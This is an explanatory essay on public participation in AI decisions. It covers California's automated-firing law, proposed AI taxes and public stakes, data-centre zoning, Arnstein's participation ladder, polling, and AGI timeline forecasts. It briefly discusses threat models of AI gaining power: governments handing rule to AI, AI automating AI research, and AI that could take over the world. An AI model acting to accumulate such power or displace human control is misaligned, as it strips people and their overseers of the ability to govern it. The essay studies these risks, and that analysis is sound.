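# Public participation in the economic and political choices that advanced AI brings, whatever the timeline

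## What is being decided, and what taking part means

Public participation means that people who are neither officeholders nor appointed experts take part in a decision. Much of the classic writing on it concerns housing and local services. Advanced AI brings more decisions in which the public might take part. Some concern a single workplace or plot of land, while others concern who owns the companies that build the technology and how fast they develop it. Different bodies make these decisions under different rules, so someone who wants a say first has to find out which body is responsible.

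### The choices, and who makes them now

Employers ordinarily decide whom to dismiss and what tools to use, within limits that legislatures set. California changed those limits on 30 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act. From 1 July 2027, employers in the state may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. An employer who relies on one "primarily" must have a human corroborate the result, for instance from personnel files or witness interviews. The statute does not define "primarily", as the National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) points out, so courts will probably help decide where the limits fall. The governor also had considerable influence. In 2025 Newsom vetoed a bill of the same name which, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For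 the Workplace* (2026), would also have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors.

Congress sets federal taxes. In August 2026, Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs introduced a bill to tax AI companies on either their revenue from AI services or the value of the tokens their models use (the small units of text in which providers measure usage). Fortune (2026) reported that the rate would rise automatically if unemployment climbed, and that the money would go toward creating jobs in areas such as housing construction and elder care. Congress's official record shows that the bill, H.R. 10044, was sent to two House committees.

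Founders and investors control most of the large AI companies. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to move half the stock of the largest ones into a public fund, which would pay every American a dividend. The public would own the shares, but a seven-person commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote them and could block company decisions, according to the Associated Press' *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026). TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* gave the bill virtually no chance of passing. Meanwhile, the executive branch has bought stakes in 41 companies, including 10% of the chipmaker Intel, according to a Cato Institute count cited in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Tad DeHaven, an analyst at the think tank, says the administration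 acted without congressional approval.

County boards and city councils make most of the decisions about where to build data centres, which house the computers that AI runs on. A company that wants to build one on farmland typically has to ask the county to rezone the land, and the county can refuse. US data-centre construction reached a record annual pace of $105.2 billion in October 2026, nearly double that of a year earlier, according to Census Bureau figures in Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026).

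The public has much less influence over the pace of development. Companies largely decide when to train and release their models. President Trump has signed an order under which the government vets new models, but the Associated Press describes the vetting as voluntary, so companies can presumably keep to their own schedules.

Legislatures, competition authorities and courts decide how far to limit the power of AI companies. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) argues that heavy investment in fixed assets has given the technology sector a stronger interest in regulatory capture, meaning control over the bodies that regulate it. In a piece reported by Common Dreams, for example, Casar wrote that AI companies are already spending hundreds of millions of dollars on elections to shape which regulations get considered. Government shareholdings raise a related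 worry, because a regulator that owns part of a company has a reason to favour it. DeHaven compared this to a referee with a personal stake in the teams.

### The economy in late 2026

In the third quarter of 2026, employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income, which is the total earned by workers, businesses and others in the country. This percentage is called the labour share. Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*, a reprint from the Wall Street Journal, reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 with a share below half. Domestic corporate profits made up a record 13.2%, against an average of 9% in the year before the pandemic. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which measures the labour share as a percentage of output, put it at 52.9% in the second quarter. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP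 slides to fresh record low* (2026) reports that this was the lowest since that series began in 1947.

The 49.6% share is not by itself evidence that AI has had an effect. The share peaked at about 58% in 1970 and began to fall in that decade, long before language models could have affected it. Economists' explanations include cheaper computing, globalization, the rise of a few very productive firms, weaker unions and lower taxes on capital. Some of the fall reflects how income is classified, since more partners in law firms and hedge funds now receive their pay in a form that the Commerce Department counts as profit. The share is also a ratio, and pre-tax domestic profits rose 23.4% over the year to the third quarter, so it could have fallen even while pay was growing. Loukas Karabarbounis, an economist at the University of Minnesota, thinks AI could already be contributing, because it can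 do tasks that highly paid people used to do, and those people may now have to accept lower salaries. That is plausible, but the overall share is not enough to separate this effect from the others.

The employment figures don't look like mass displacement either, at least so far. Unemployment fell to 4% in November 2026, the lowest since January 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). But the same report said that employers cut 6,000 jobs, 178,000 people left the workforce, and hourly wages rose only 3% in a year, the smallest gain in almost six years. Investment in AI was adding jobs in factories and construction at the time.

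Policymakers lack reliable data on how many layoffs AI has caused, according to *SB 951* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on layoff notices. Governor Newsom has since signed the bill. From January 2027, when automation wholly or substantially causes a mass layoff in California, the employer must say so in its notice and identify the job functions it is automating.

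### General AI and timeline forecasts

General AI, often called AGI, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people are paid for at least as well as they do. A timeline forecast is an estimate of when it will arrive, ideally given as probabilities over a range of years rather than a single date. Current forecasts differ by years. *AI’s Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* finds that existing models differ widely even on the narrower question of which occupations are vulnerable to AI.

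Policy debates still keep returning to timelines. One reason is that present evidence is thin, so people can argue from forecasts instead. It is hard to win support for a large jobs programme when unemployment is 4%, but easier among people who expect machines to do most office work within a few years. In The American Prospect, Casar argues for the tax by pointing to the possibility of unemployment on the scale of the Great Depression. The other reason is that laws, elections and public hearings take time. If general AI is close, a slow procedure may finish after the choice no longer matters.

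Lautz, an analyst at the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, takes a different approach in CQ Roll Call's *Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes* (2026). He described signals that might prompt policymakers to get involved: a nationwide struggle to get entry-level jobs that is connected to AI, and strong profits at AI companies. Both can be observed without a forecast. The rising rate in Casar's bill wouldn't depend on a forecast either, because it would follow measured unemployment. The forecast matters much more to the argument for passing the bill now than to how the tax would work afterwards.

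### How much power the public gets

The classic account of the degrees of public power is by Sherry Arnstein, a former adviser on citizen participation to Model Cities, a US federal programme for poor urban neighbourhoods. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) ranks eight forms of participation by how much say citizens have over the outcome. The two lowest rungs, manipulation and therapy, are substitutes for participation, in which officials try to "educate" or "cure" participants. On the next three, informing, consultation and placation, citizens may hear and speak but officials keep the right to decide. Only the top three rungs (partnership, delegated power and citizen control) give citizens actual power over the result.

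Consultation, in which the public gives views and someone else decides, needs the closest look of any rung because so much official participation stops there. Arnstein's examples show that consultation can change a decision, but that officials control whether it does. In New Haven, officials presented residents with a finished funding proposal and asked for a show of hands on each part, including whether people favoured a health clinic. In Denver, planners had assumed that residents who paid high prices at local shops needed consumer education. The residents explained that the shopkeepers also gave credit and cashed their wage cheques, and the planners dropped the lessons in favour of new credit institutions.

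Residents got further in Philadelphia. Their organisation won five of the eleven seats on the policy committee, and no plan could go to the city council until the two sides had negotiated their differences. The council still kept a final veto under federal law. Only about fifteen of the first 75 Model Cities shared significant power with residents, and in all but one of those it happened because residents had angrily demanded it, not on the city's initiative. Arnstein acknowledged that the ladder simplifies and that the real world might have 150 rungs.

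Public agencies now often use a milder scale from the International Association for Public Participation. The IAP2 (2019) version has five levels, each with a promise to the public. The two scales correspond roughly as follows.

| Degree of power | Arnstein's rungs | IAP2 level | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being informed | Informing | Inform | Officials |
| Consultation | Consultation, placation | Consult, involve | Officials, after hearing views |
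| Shared decision | Partnership | Collaborate | Officials and public, by agreement |
| Binding decision | Delegated power, citizen control | Empower | The public |

A binding decision is one that the authorities or the parties must carry out. The scales match only loosely in places, since an agency can "collaborate" and still make the final decision. They also differ in purpose. Arnstein thought participation without a redistribution of power was an empty ritual, so she considered higher levels better, whereas the newer scale helps an agency choose a level and be honest about it. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Spectrum of engagement* notes that US agencies generally may not delegate their authority to decide, so the top level is often unavailable.

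### Four channels

People can reach a decision by several routes, and the route does not settle how much power they have when they get there.

Voting is open to more people than any other form of participation, and its result is usually binding. But a vote for a candidate covers AI along with every other issue. When Democrats won back Congress on 3 November 2026, the Los Angeles Times named the high cost of living as one reason, and it would be hard to tell from that result what voters wanted done about data centres or token taxes. A ballot measure on a single question shows more clearly what voters want, but someone has to get it onto the ballot first.

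Bargaining is negotiation between an organised group and whoever holds the power, most often a union and an employer. The agreement binds both sides, so bargaining is the closest form of participation to Arnstein's partnership. She observed that partnership works best when citizens have an organised base and the money to hire their own experts. Most American workers have no such base. NDTV's *Amazon's Revenue Soars* reports that the share with union representation fell from 20.1% in 1983 to 10.0% in 2025. Unions also act for a wider public when they lobby, and the Office of Rep. Greg Casar lists two large unions as supporters of the AI tax.

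Deliberation is discussion in which participants hear evidence and each other's reasons before they give a view. Organisers often fill the seats by lottery so that the group resembles the population. Arnstein illustrates the problem that deliberation is meant to solve with surveys of poor mothers. Survey after survey found that they most wanted small playgrounds, but most of the women had answered without knowing what else they could ask for. Arnstein suggests that playgrounds might have ranked lower if the women had known that free health insurance was an option. An early version of the IAP2 scale puts citizen juries, which are small deliberative panels, on its top level beside ballots. That seems generous, because a panel's conclusions are binding only if an authority has agreed to that beforehand.

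An open call for comment is the cheapest of the four. An agency publishes a proposal, anyone may respond, and the agency decides. Because respondents choose to take part, they may differ from the rest of the public.

The distortion from self-selection can be large. Suppose a town has 10,000 adults, of whom 4,000 oppose a planned data centre and 6,000 accept it. If one in ten opponents and one in fifty of the others send a comment, the council receives 400 comments against and 120 in favour, so 77% of the comments oppose a project that 40% of the town opposes. More comments do not help if the imbalance stays the same. If the true share of opponents is *p*, and opponents are *k* times as likely to write in, their share of the comments is *pk* / (*pk* + 1 − *p*), whatever the size of the town. At *p* = 0.4, a *k* of only 1.5 makes the comments evenly split. A random sample of 500 residents,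 if all of them answered, would land within about four points of the true 40% nineteen times out of twenty. In practice some decline, which reintroduces self-selection.

The people who don't take part are often those with the most at stake. Arnstein reports that the residents who took part in the Model Cities programme came mainly from the upwardly mobile working class, and that their agreement was unlikely to reflect the views of the unemployed, the young or the poorest. A council therefore can't reliably learn what the town thinks by counting comments. It may still learn a great deal by reading them, since a single resident who knows that the site floods every spring can change the decision.

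## Why the public should have a say, and the objections

The simplest argument for public participation is that people affected by a decision, like the residents missing from the Model Cities meetings, should have a say in it, however little they know about the subject. Other arguments are based on what makes power legitimate, what ordinary people know that experts don't, or what concentrated wealth does to a democracy. It matters which argument someone relies on, because they support different kinds of participation and have different weaknesses.

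### Having a stake

The argument for public participation is that people should have a say in decisions that significantly affect their basic interests, such as their income, home or safety. Decisions about AI affect those interests, for instance when a company automates a department or a county rezones a field for a data centre. So the department's employees and the people living next to the field should have a say.

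Political theorists call the first premise the all-affected-interests principle. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces its appeal to the basic intuition that having a say lets people shape their lives together, and that without one they are subject to forces they barely control. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, described this lack of control in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). He can picture self-driving trucks running day and night on Interstate 35, and he doesn't think he can do anything to control where AI goes.

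It is hard to define who is "affected" by a decision. On the natural reading, everyone whom the decision actually affects gets a vote, but who that is depends on the outcome, so nobody could list the voters until the vote was over. For example, if a county approves a data centre, its residents live with the noise and the power lines, but if it refuses, the company may build in the next county and affect different people. A coherent rule therefore has to include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. Choosing what goes on the agenda is also a decision, so the rule has to include still more people. In his 2007 paper *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, the philosopher Robert Goodin concluded that the principle, taken seriously, would give virtually everyone in the world a vote on virtually everything.

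Giving people in other countries a say is less absurd for AI than it sounds. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes how an AI company could put a regional headquarters in a tax haven and charge its foreign subsidiaries for using its intellectual property. It would then report little profit in the countries where its products displace workers. Those countries would lose the workers' income tax and struggle to tax the company instead. An accountant in Lisbon may therefore have as much at stake in US policy on AI companies as an accountant in Ohio, but has no vote on it. A US election or public panel limited to US residents would exclude the accountant in Lisbon, and so would not meet the principle that people affected by a decision should have a say in it.

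One reply is to protect outsiders rather than give them a vote. *Defining the demos* argues that democracy is about a people acting together, not counting up interests. Individuals may run their own lives as long as they don't injure others, and a country could be free to govern itself under a similar limit. That seems right but incomplete, because someone outside the country has to set and enforce the limit. Partly for this reason, *How to Make AI Serve the Public*, from One Project, a nonprofit that campaigns for democratic control of AI, proposes a global assembly.

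Another remedy is to give people influence in proportion to their stakes. In *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö contrasts this with giving everyone affected an equal chance to take part, and finds proportional influence the better fit if democracy is a method of adding up interests. The two rules can give opposite results. Suppose automating a service costs 100 workers $30,000 a year each and saves 10,000 customers $200 a year each. With equal votes, the customers win by a hundred to one. If votes are weighted by the money at stake, the workers win by $3 million to $2 million. In practice, someone would have to measure the stakes, and everyone would have a reason to exaggerate theirs.

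The principle can also reach too far into private life, because what one person does with AI affects others. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley worries about a "homogenizing" idea of democracy, in which reformers look for the majority's true values, organise society around them and push minorities to go along. So a right to take part in decisions about AI needs some limit on which decisions are open to a vote.

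The argument therefore remains strong where effects are large and local, as with a dismissal policy or a rezoning. It helps much less in determining who should decide how fast companies develop general AI. It also supports only "a say", which a well-run consultation might provide.

### Permission to build general AI

In *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?*, Lazar and Pascal (2024) ask for the public to have much more than a say. Seth Lazar is a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alex Pascal worked on AI policy in the Biden White House.

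1. In a democracy the people are sovereign, and govern together as equals, at least through their representatives.
2. General AI could reshape the economy, politics and communities more than any earlier invention.
3. Building it is a choice. Societies have held back technologies before, human cloning among them.
4. A few people at a few companies now make that choice, and a company's board cannot represent everyone whose life it would change.

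Some argue that the public should decide whether to pursue general AI at all. They consider safety rules necessary but not enough, because writing rules about how to build something assumes that someone will build it.

The third premise is the easiest to doubt. Governments did not treat cloning as a contest they had to win, whereas President Trump opposes slowing AI down because he thinks China would gain an advantage. If one country's voters refuse their consent, general AI could still be built elsewhere. Companies also improve their models step by step, so there may be no single launch to vote on. Lazar and Pascal want the public to decide "explicitly and affirmatively", but they don't set out a procedure.

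Lazar and Pascal give a reason for asking the public early. If general AI is better than officials at governing, they argue, people will be tempted to let it enforce rules, then write them, and eventually choose society's priorities. Elections would continue but decide very little. People would hand over their power voluntarily, so this could happen even if the AI were not hostile and never escaped human control. Lazar and Pascal cite decades of research on automation, in which people who supervise a machine tend to fail at the critical moment. It is speculative to extend this finding to whole governments, but if it applies, a public that waited to see how general AI turned out might no longer be able to refuse it.

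#### Is elected government enough?

In *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher at Syracuse University, rejects the demand that more people be more involved in more decisions about AI, and gives five objections. Much of AI development isn't the kind of activity that needs public authorisation. New participatory bodies would duplicate existing ones. They would also use up time and money, creating injustices of their own. The public has moral blind spots. And participation is the wrong remedy for the harms that prompt people to ask for it. Himmelreich would instead democratise the agencies and executives that already carry out collective decisions.

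Himmelreich's disagreement with Lazar and Pascal is narrower than it looks. Lazar and Pascal's first premise allows the people to govern through representatives, so an act of Congress licensing the pursuit of general AI would presumably satisfy them, and Himmelreich could hardly object to one. They disagree about how to interpret the absence of such an act. Congress could ban or license general AI and has done neither, which might mean that legislators have decided to let companies proceed, or might be the result of gridlock or successful lobbying.

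Polls offer evidence both for and against the claim that Congress is failing to represent the public on AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, think the government has done too little to regulate AI, while 8% think it has done too much. However, Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) ranked AI 29th out of 39 issues by importance to voters, so Congress may be representing them quite well even if it neglects AI. This defence may not last, because the same research found that AI had risen in importance more than any other issue in a year.

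Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, argue that eight common sceptical arguments rest on misconceptions. They also acknowledge that people still disagree about what "democratizing AI" means, and some of the dispute seems to be about the definition. Himmelreich's objection about cost is hard to answer if participation means inviting everybody to everything, but it is much weaker if organisers choose one small group by lot and pay its members for their time.

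#### Delay while rivals advance

One objection is that if companies in one country had to wait for permission, companies elsewhere might go ead without it. Some voters share this concern. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported on a December 2025 survey of 1,001 registered voters, in which eight in ten favoured developing AI carefully to manage the risks and two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly.

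But those questions made people choose one or the other. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 2026) reported the views of 2,051 adults. Most wanted slower development, and most also thought the US must develop AI faster than China. Doing both is hard unless China slows down too. *AI Governance*, a spring 2026 survey by Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, found that 83% supported slowing the development of general AI until people understand the risks better. That question mentioned no trade-off. When asked to choose between international coordination and full US control over its own AI, people split 49 to 41.

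One Project replies that a citizens' assembly can produce policy in weeks, which is faster than most legislatures. The meetings probably can be that quick, but somebody has to recruit the members beforehand and pass a law afterwards. Its better point is that a handful of democratic countries already control the supply of advanced chips and cooperate on export controls, so they could enforce a common rule without China's agreement.

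The delay objection also applies to fewer decisions than people sometimes suggest. A union contract about monitoring software doesn't give foreign laboratories a lead, and a dividend from AI profits doesn't do so directly. The objection is strongest against Lazar and Pascal's demand, which would delay the technology itself.

### What ordinary people know

The political theorist Hélène Landemore has made a general argument from cases like the Denver planners' mistake about local shops. Useful information and ways of thinking are spread across the population, and experts with similar training tend to miss the same things. A more inclusive group should therefore make better decisions, even if its average member is less able.

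Landemore draws on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page about groups of problem-solvers. Each member improves the current proposal until they get stuck, then passes it on. People who think alike get stuck on the same proposals. A diverse group stops only when no member can improve the proposal, and under the theorem's assumptions that happens only at the best solution.

A simpler calculation shows why it helps to involve more people. Let *q* be the chance that one person fails to see an improvement to a flawed plan. If *n* people think independently, the chance that they all miss it is *q*ⁿ. If *q* is 0.8, that chance is about 11% for ten people and about 1% for twenty. If twenty experts all had the same blind spot, the chance would still be 80%.

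Jonathan Benson replied in 2021 that this advantage shrinks as problems grow in scope and complexity. The theorem assumes that everyone recognises a better proposal as soon as someone voices it. If the chance that they do is *r*, the group improves the plan with probability *r*(1 − *q*ⁿ). Adding people moves 1 − *q*ⁿ closer to 1 but doesn't change *r*, so if *r* is 0.3, even a million participants would improve the plan only 30% of the time.

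In Denver, *r* was close to 1 because anyone could see the point about credit once a resident had made it. It is presumably much lower for a question such as how a tax on tokens would change investment over ten years, so the group might well vote down a better tax even if someone proposed it.

Many advocates of participation deal with this by dividing the work. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, would have the public identify problems and set values and priorities, while experts work out the technical implementation. This keeps the public on questions where *r* is fairly high. But questions of value can't always be separated from technical ones. For example, whether a person should have to approve every automated dismissal depends partly on values and partly on whether human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes. The automation research that Lazar and Pascal cite gives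 some reason to doubt that they do, and a panel that never heard about it could choose a safeguard that doesn't work.

Most people also say they know little about AI. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll of adults, only 14% said they knew "a great deal" about it and 31% "a good amount", while 34% said "just some" and 19% "hardly anything". Those figures had barely changed in a year. A payroll clerk who knows nothing about language models can still know which errors the payroll software makes, so the figures weaken Landemore's argument less than they might seem to. They matter more when the public has to judge the technology itself.

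The usual answer is to inform people before asking them. In the summer of 2025, the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland gave 1,202 adults a briefing and the best arguments for and against proposals on AI, after experts from each side had checked the material. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a more demanding version from October 2025, in which 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado discussed the proposals in Colorado's consumer AI law. The organisers compared them with control groups, which helps to separate the effects of the discussion from changes that would have happened anyway.

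One Project cites a meta-analysis of 100 studies in which taking part in deliberation increased people's political knowledge and the quality of their reasoning. That answers the objection for participants, but everyone else knows as little as before and may see no reason to accept a conclusion they would not have reached themselves. Whoever writes the briefing also gains much influence over the result.

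### Keeping power from concentrating

The arguments so far don't depend on AI changing the distribution of power, but Bell and Korinek (2024) argue in *AI's economic peril to democracy* that it will. High inequality weakens democratic institutions by giving the wealthy more political influence and making everyone else angrier, and weaker democracies are less able to reduce inequality. Bell and Korinek think a sudden shock, such as AI displacing workers on a large scale, could speed up this cycle until society settles into a state with far greater inequality and little voice for ordinary citizens.

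Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, describes in more detail how the loop might run.

1. The best AI models remain expensive to build, so only a few companies supply them. Governments want growth and fear China, so they exempt those companies from rules on land, energy and data.
2. The companies buy up firms in other industries. They can also raise their prices once a customer has dismissed its staff and reorganised around AI, because the customer can't easily go back.
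3. They spend the profits on lobbying, political donations and persuasion. They can also threaten to cut off access for anyone who opposes them.
4. Displaced workers stop paying income tax and start needing support. The government turns to the AI companies for revenue, and in return the companies gain influence over what it funds.
5. The companies use that influence to win further exemptions, which returns the process to the first step.

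The second mechanism is the public's loss of leverage over elites, which could happen however many companies there are. Carvalho, following work by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, argues that European elites gave up wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries partly because riots and strikes threatened them and partly because they needed educated, healthy workers. If machines can do the work, a strike threatens nobody, and the rich lose their material interest in paying for schools and hospitals. Surveillance could also weaken protest. Carvalho cites research by Martin Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China bought facial-recognition technology after unrest and that it helped them suppress further unrest.

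In the most extreme version of the scenario, a family that owns a car factory converts it to make robots, and the robots grow the family's food and clean its house. The family no longer buys or sells anything, so the state has no transactions to tax.

Carvalho calls the catastrophic version of this a tail risk. The third step is the best supported, since AI companies already spend heavily on politics. On the fourth, Dorrell reports in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* that taxes on employment supplied just over 67% of US government revenue in 2024 and 46% in the UK. If those taxes fell by a tenth and nothing else changed, the US would lose almost 7% of its revenue and the UK almost 5%. US unemployment is still low, so this fall in revenue hasn't begun there.

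Governments could tax capital more instead, but that also has a cost. When researchers at the International Monetary Fund modelled a 15% tax on capital income in the UK, households' total losses were more than twice the revenue it raised.

The first step is the weakest. Carvalho notes that the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 made it more plausible that advanced AI will be cheap and widely available. In that case the model companies would have far less power, although the platforms that sell AI services might take their place. People may also fight back long before the loop is complete. Dorrell points to US dockworkers and Hollywood writers, who went on strike and won limits on automation. Their success also fits Carvalho's second mechanism, because they won while employers still needed them.

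Even if the loop is real, it justifies public participation only if participation actually shifts power. Consultation doesn't, so the power argument supports only the upper rungs of Arnstein's ladder. Participatory budgeting, in which residents decide how to spend part of a public budget, is only one of Bell and Korinek's recommendations, alongside stronger unions, tax reform, antitrust enforcement and limits on the political influence of money. Carvalho gives competition policy the central role.

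Public participation is also vulnerable to capture. If AI companies can bend a legislature to their interests, they can presumably do the same to a citizens' panel. One Project itself gives the example of broadcasting. In the 1920s Congress declared the airwaves public property and made broadcasters trustees with duties to the public, but the industry lobbied those duties away over the following decades.

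Justin Rosenstein, who founded One Project, replies in *I helped build Facebook and saw it go wrong* (2026) that citizens chosen by lot have no donors to please and no re-election to seek. This deals with one route to capture, but a company can still influence who sets the question or which experts give evidence, and it can lobby the officials who receive the recommendations. By then the panel has usually disbanded, whereas a union or a public shareholder stays in place and can defend what it has won. The power argument therefore probably favours lasting organisations over one-off events.

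### What people say they want

Most Americans want AI to be governed. In the October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. But the Los Angeles Times reported that about four in ten trusted neither party on AI.

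Survey respondents agree much less about who should be in charge. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, surveyed a representative sample of 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025. When asked how important it is that a responsible entity monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems, 78% rated it at least 6 out of 10. But when asked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems, more people chose "none of the above" than any other answer. Partnerships between governments and companies, or between several countries, were the most popular of the named options.

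Sargent and colleagues treat respondents who chose "none of the above" as having no opinion. Some of them may have wanted an option that wasn't there, since the list included governments and private firms but no body of ordinary citizens.

Other lists gave similar results. The voters in the Fox News survey divided almost evenly between the tech industry (28%), state governments (26%) and Congress (24%). When the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, asked who should determine the development of advanced AI, the top three answers were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations. Fathom found that 71% trusted independent experts and 37% trusted elected officials. People who distrust politicians seem to turn to experts first, so their distrust doesn't necessarily mean they want to decide for themselves.

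The most striking figure in favour of participation is that 66% of Americans support "citizen panels helping set AI rules". Rosenstein published it in Fortune in March 2026, and One Project repeats it. Both credit the polling firm Blue Rose Research, but neither gives the poll's question wording, sample or date.

Blue Rose Research's own report from that month contains the other number Rosenstein quotes, that 79% worry about the government having no plan for job losses from AI. It gives the question's wording and the sample, 6,594 people surveyed online on 11 March 2026. It contains no question about citizen panels, and it compares Harris, swing and Trump voters, whereas Rosenstein says the 66% holds among Biden voters. The 66% may well come from a question the firm hasn't published, but nobody can judge how much it means without the wording. "Helping" to set rules could describe anything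 from a binding decision to a meeting that officials ignore.

Answers to polls about AI depend heavily on wording. In the same report, 44% were optimistic about "the future development" of AI, but only 18% were optimistic about its long-term impact on society. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, accuses Blue Rose of asking leading questions and testing messages for Democrats. It objects, for example, to a question that set help for displaced workers against incentives that let tech companies "profit while eliminating jobs". The criticism of that question is fair, and Blue Rose's report does end by measuring which videos raise support for Democrats. But these flaws don't show that the public's unease is an artefact of Blue Rose's methods. Blue Rose found that 57% thought AI was moving too fast, which is lower than the 64% found by the Associated Press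 and NORC.

Fathom's survey is more useful here because it asked the same people about rules and about having a say. Of the respondents, 90% rated child safety "very important" and 43% gave that rating to community input in AI decisions. Fathom describes support for items like community input as "wide but shallow". People showed more interest when the alternative was leaving the matter to companies. In that case, 53% preferred shared decision-making and 35% preferred the companies. However, "shared" might mean shared with regulators or experts rather than the public.

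## How far the case depends on when general AI arrives

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but forecasters disagree by decades about when general AI will arrive. Someone who expects it next year and someone who expects it in 2045 could accept the same arguments for giving the public a say and still disagree about what to do first. Some of those arguments hold whenever general AI arrives, while others hold only if it is close or only if it isn't.

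### What forecasters expect in late 2026

The shortest prominent timeline comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group known for *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will likely arrive in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, a level beyond general AI, will arrive before 2028.

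Less than three months earlier, even the author who expected a superhuman AI researcher soonest had given it only even odds of arriving before 2029. The main reason for the change was a report by METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI models can do. METR estimated that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was improving its AI about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company, but that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. So outsiders mostly can't judge how good the data are.

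Other forecasters have also shortened their timelines. Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that Sentinel, a forecasting group that watches for global catastrophes, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Earlier in 2026 Sentinel had given a median of 2039 for AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, so the 2031 date may be for a less demanding milestone. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, argued in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is slightly less likely than not.

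Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, is at the other end. In 2025, Erdil expected AI to take about 20 years to automate all remote work. That estimate is now old, and Erdil's forecasts had already been getting shorter, so Erdil may no longer expect 2045. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey from April and May, gives a more recent long forecast. Its median expert gave an 80% chance of general AI before 2100 and, if it does arrive, expected it in 2050. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, is in between. In a July interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord still gave 2038 as the median.

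| Forecast | Made in | Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Sentinel, in Croxton | November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| Ord, in Wiblin | July 2026 | AI that could take over the world and at least doubles the speed of scientific progress | Median 2038 |
| Erdil, at Epoch AI | 2025 | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 |
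| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |

Some of the disagreement is about definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's milestone requires AI to do at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every such occupation, a much higher bar than doing most paid intellectual work. Its 2050 figure is also conditional. Multiplying the two medians suggests about a 40% chance by 2050. The experts gave a conditional 25% chance by 2039, which suggests about a 20% chance by then. Both results are rough estimates.

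The recent record favours the shorter forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, had underestimated it most. The leaders of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic. Experts in the institute's own survey also underestimated progress. They predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would manage software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% success. Before the survey closed, METR reported a model that could manage 3.1 hours.

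But success on tests may not carry over to ordinary work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites internal data from OpenAI and Google, where AI handles much shorter tasks than the famous charts imply. The length of tasks AI could complete at OpenAI also grew far more slowly between June and October than those charts predicted. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, the company METR studied, so Naam and METR could both be right, but about different companies. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) lists the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting general AI.

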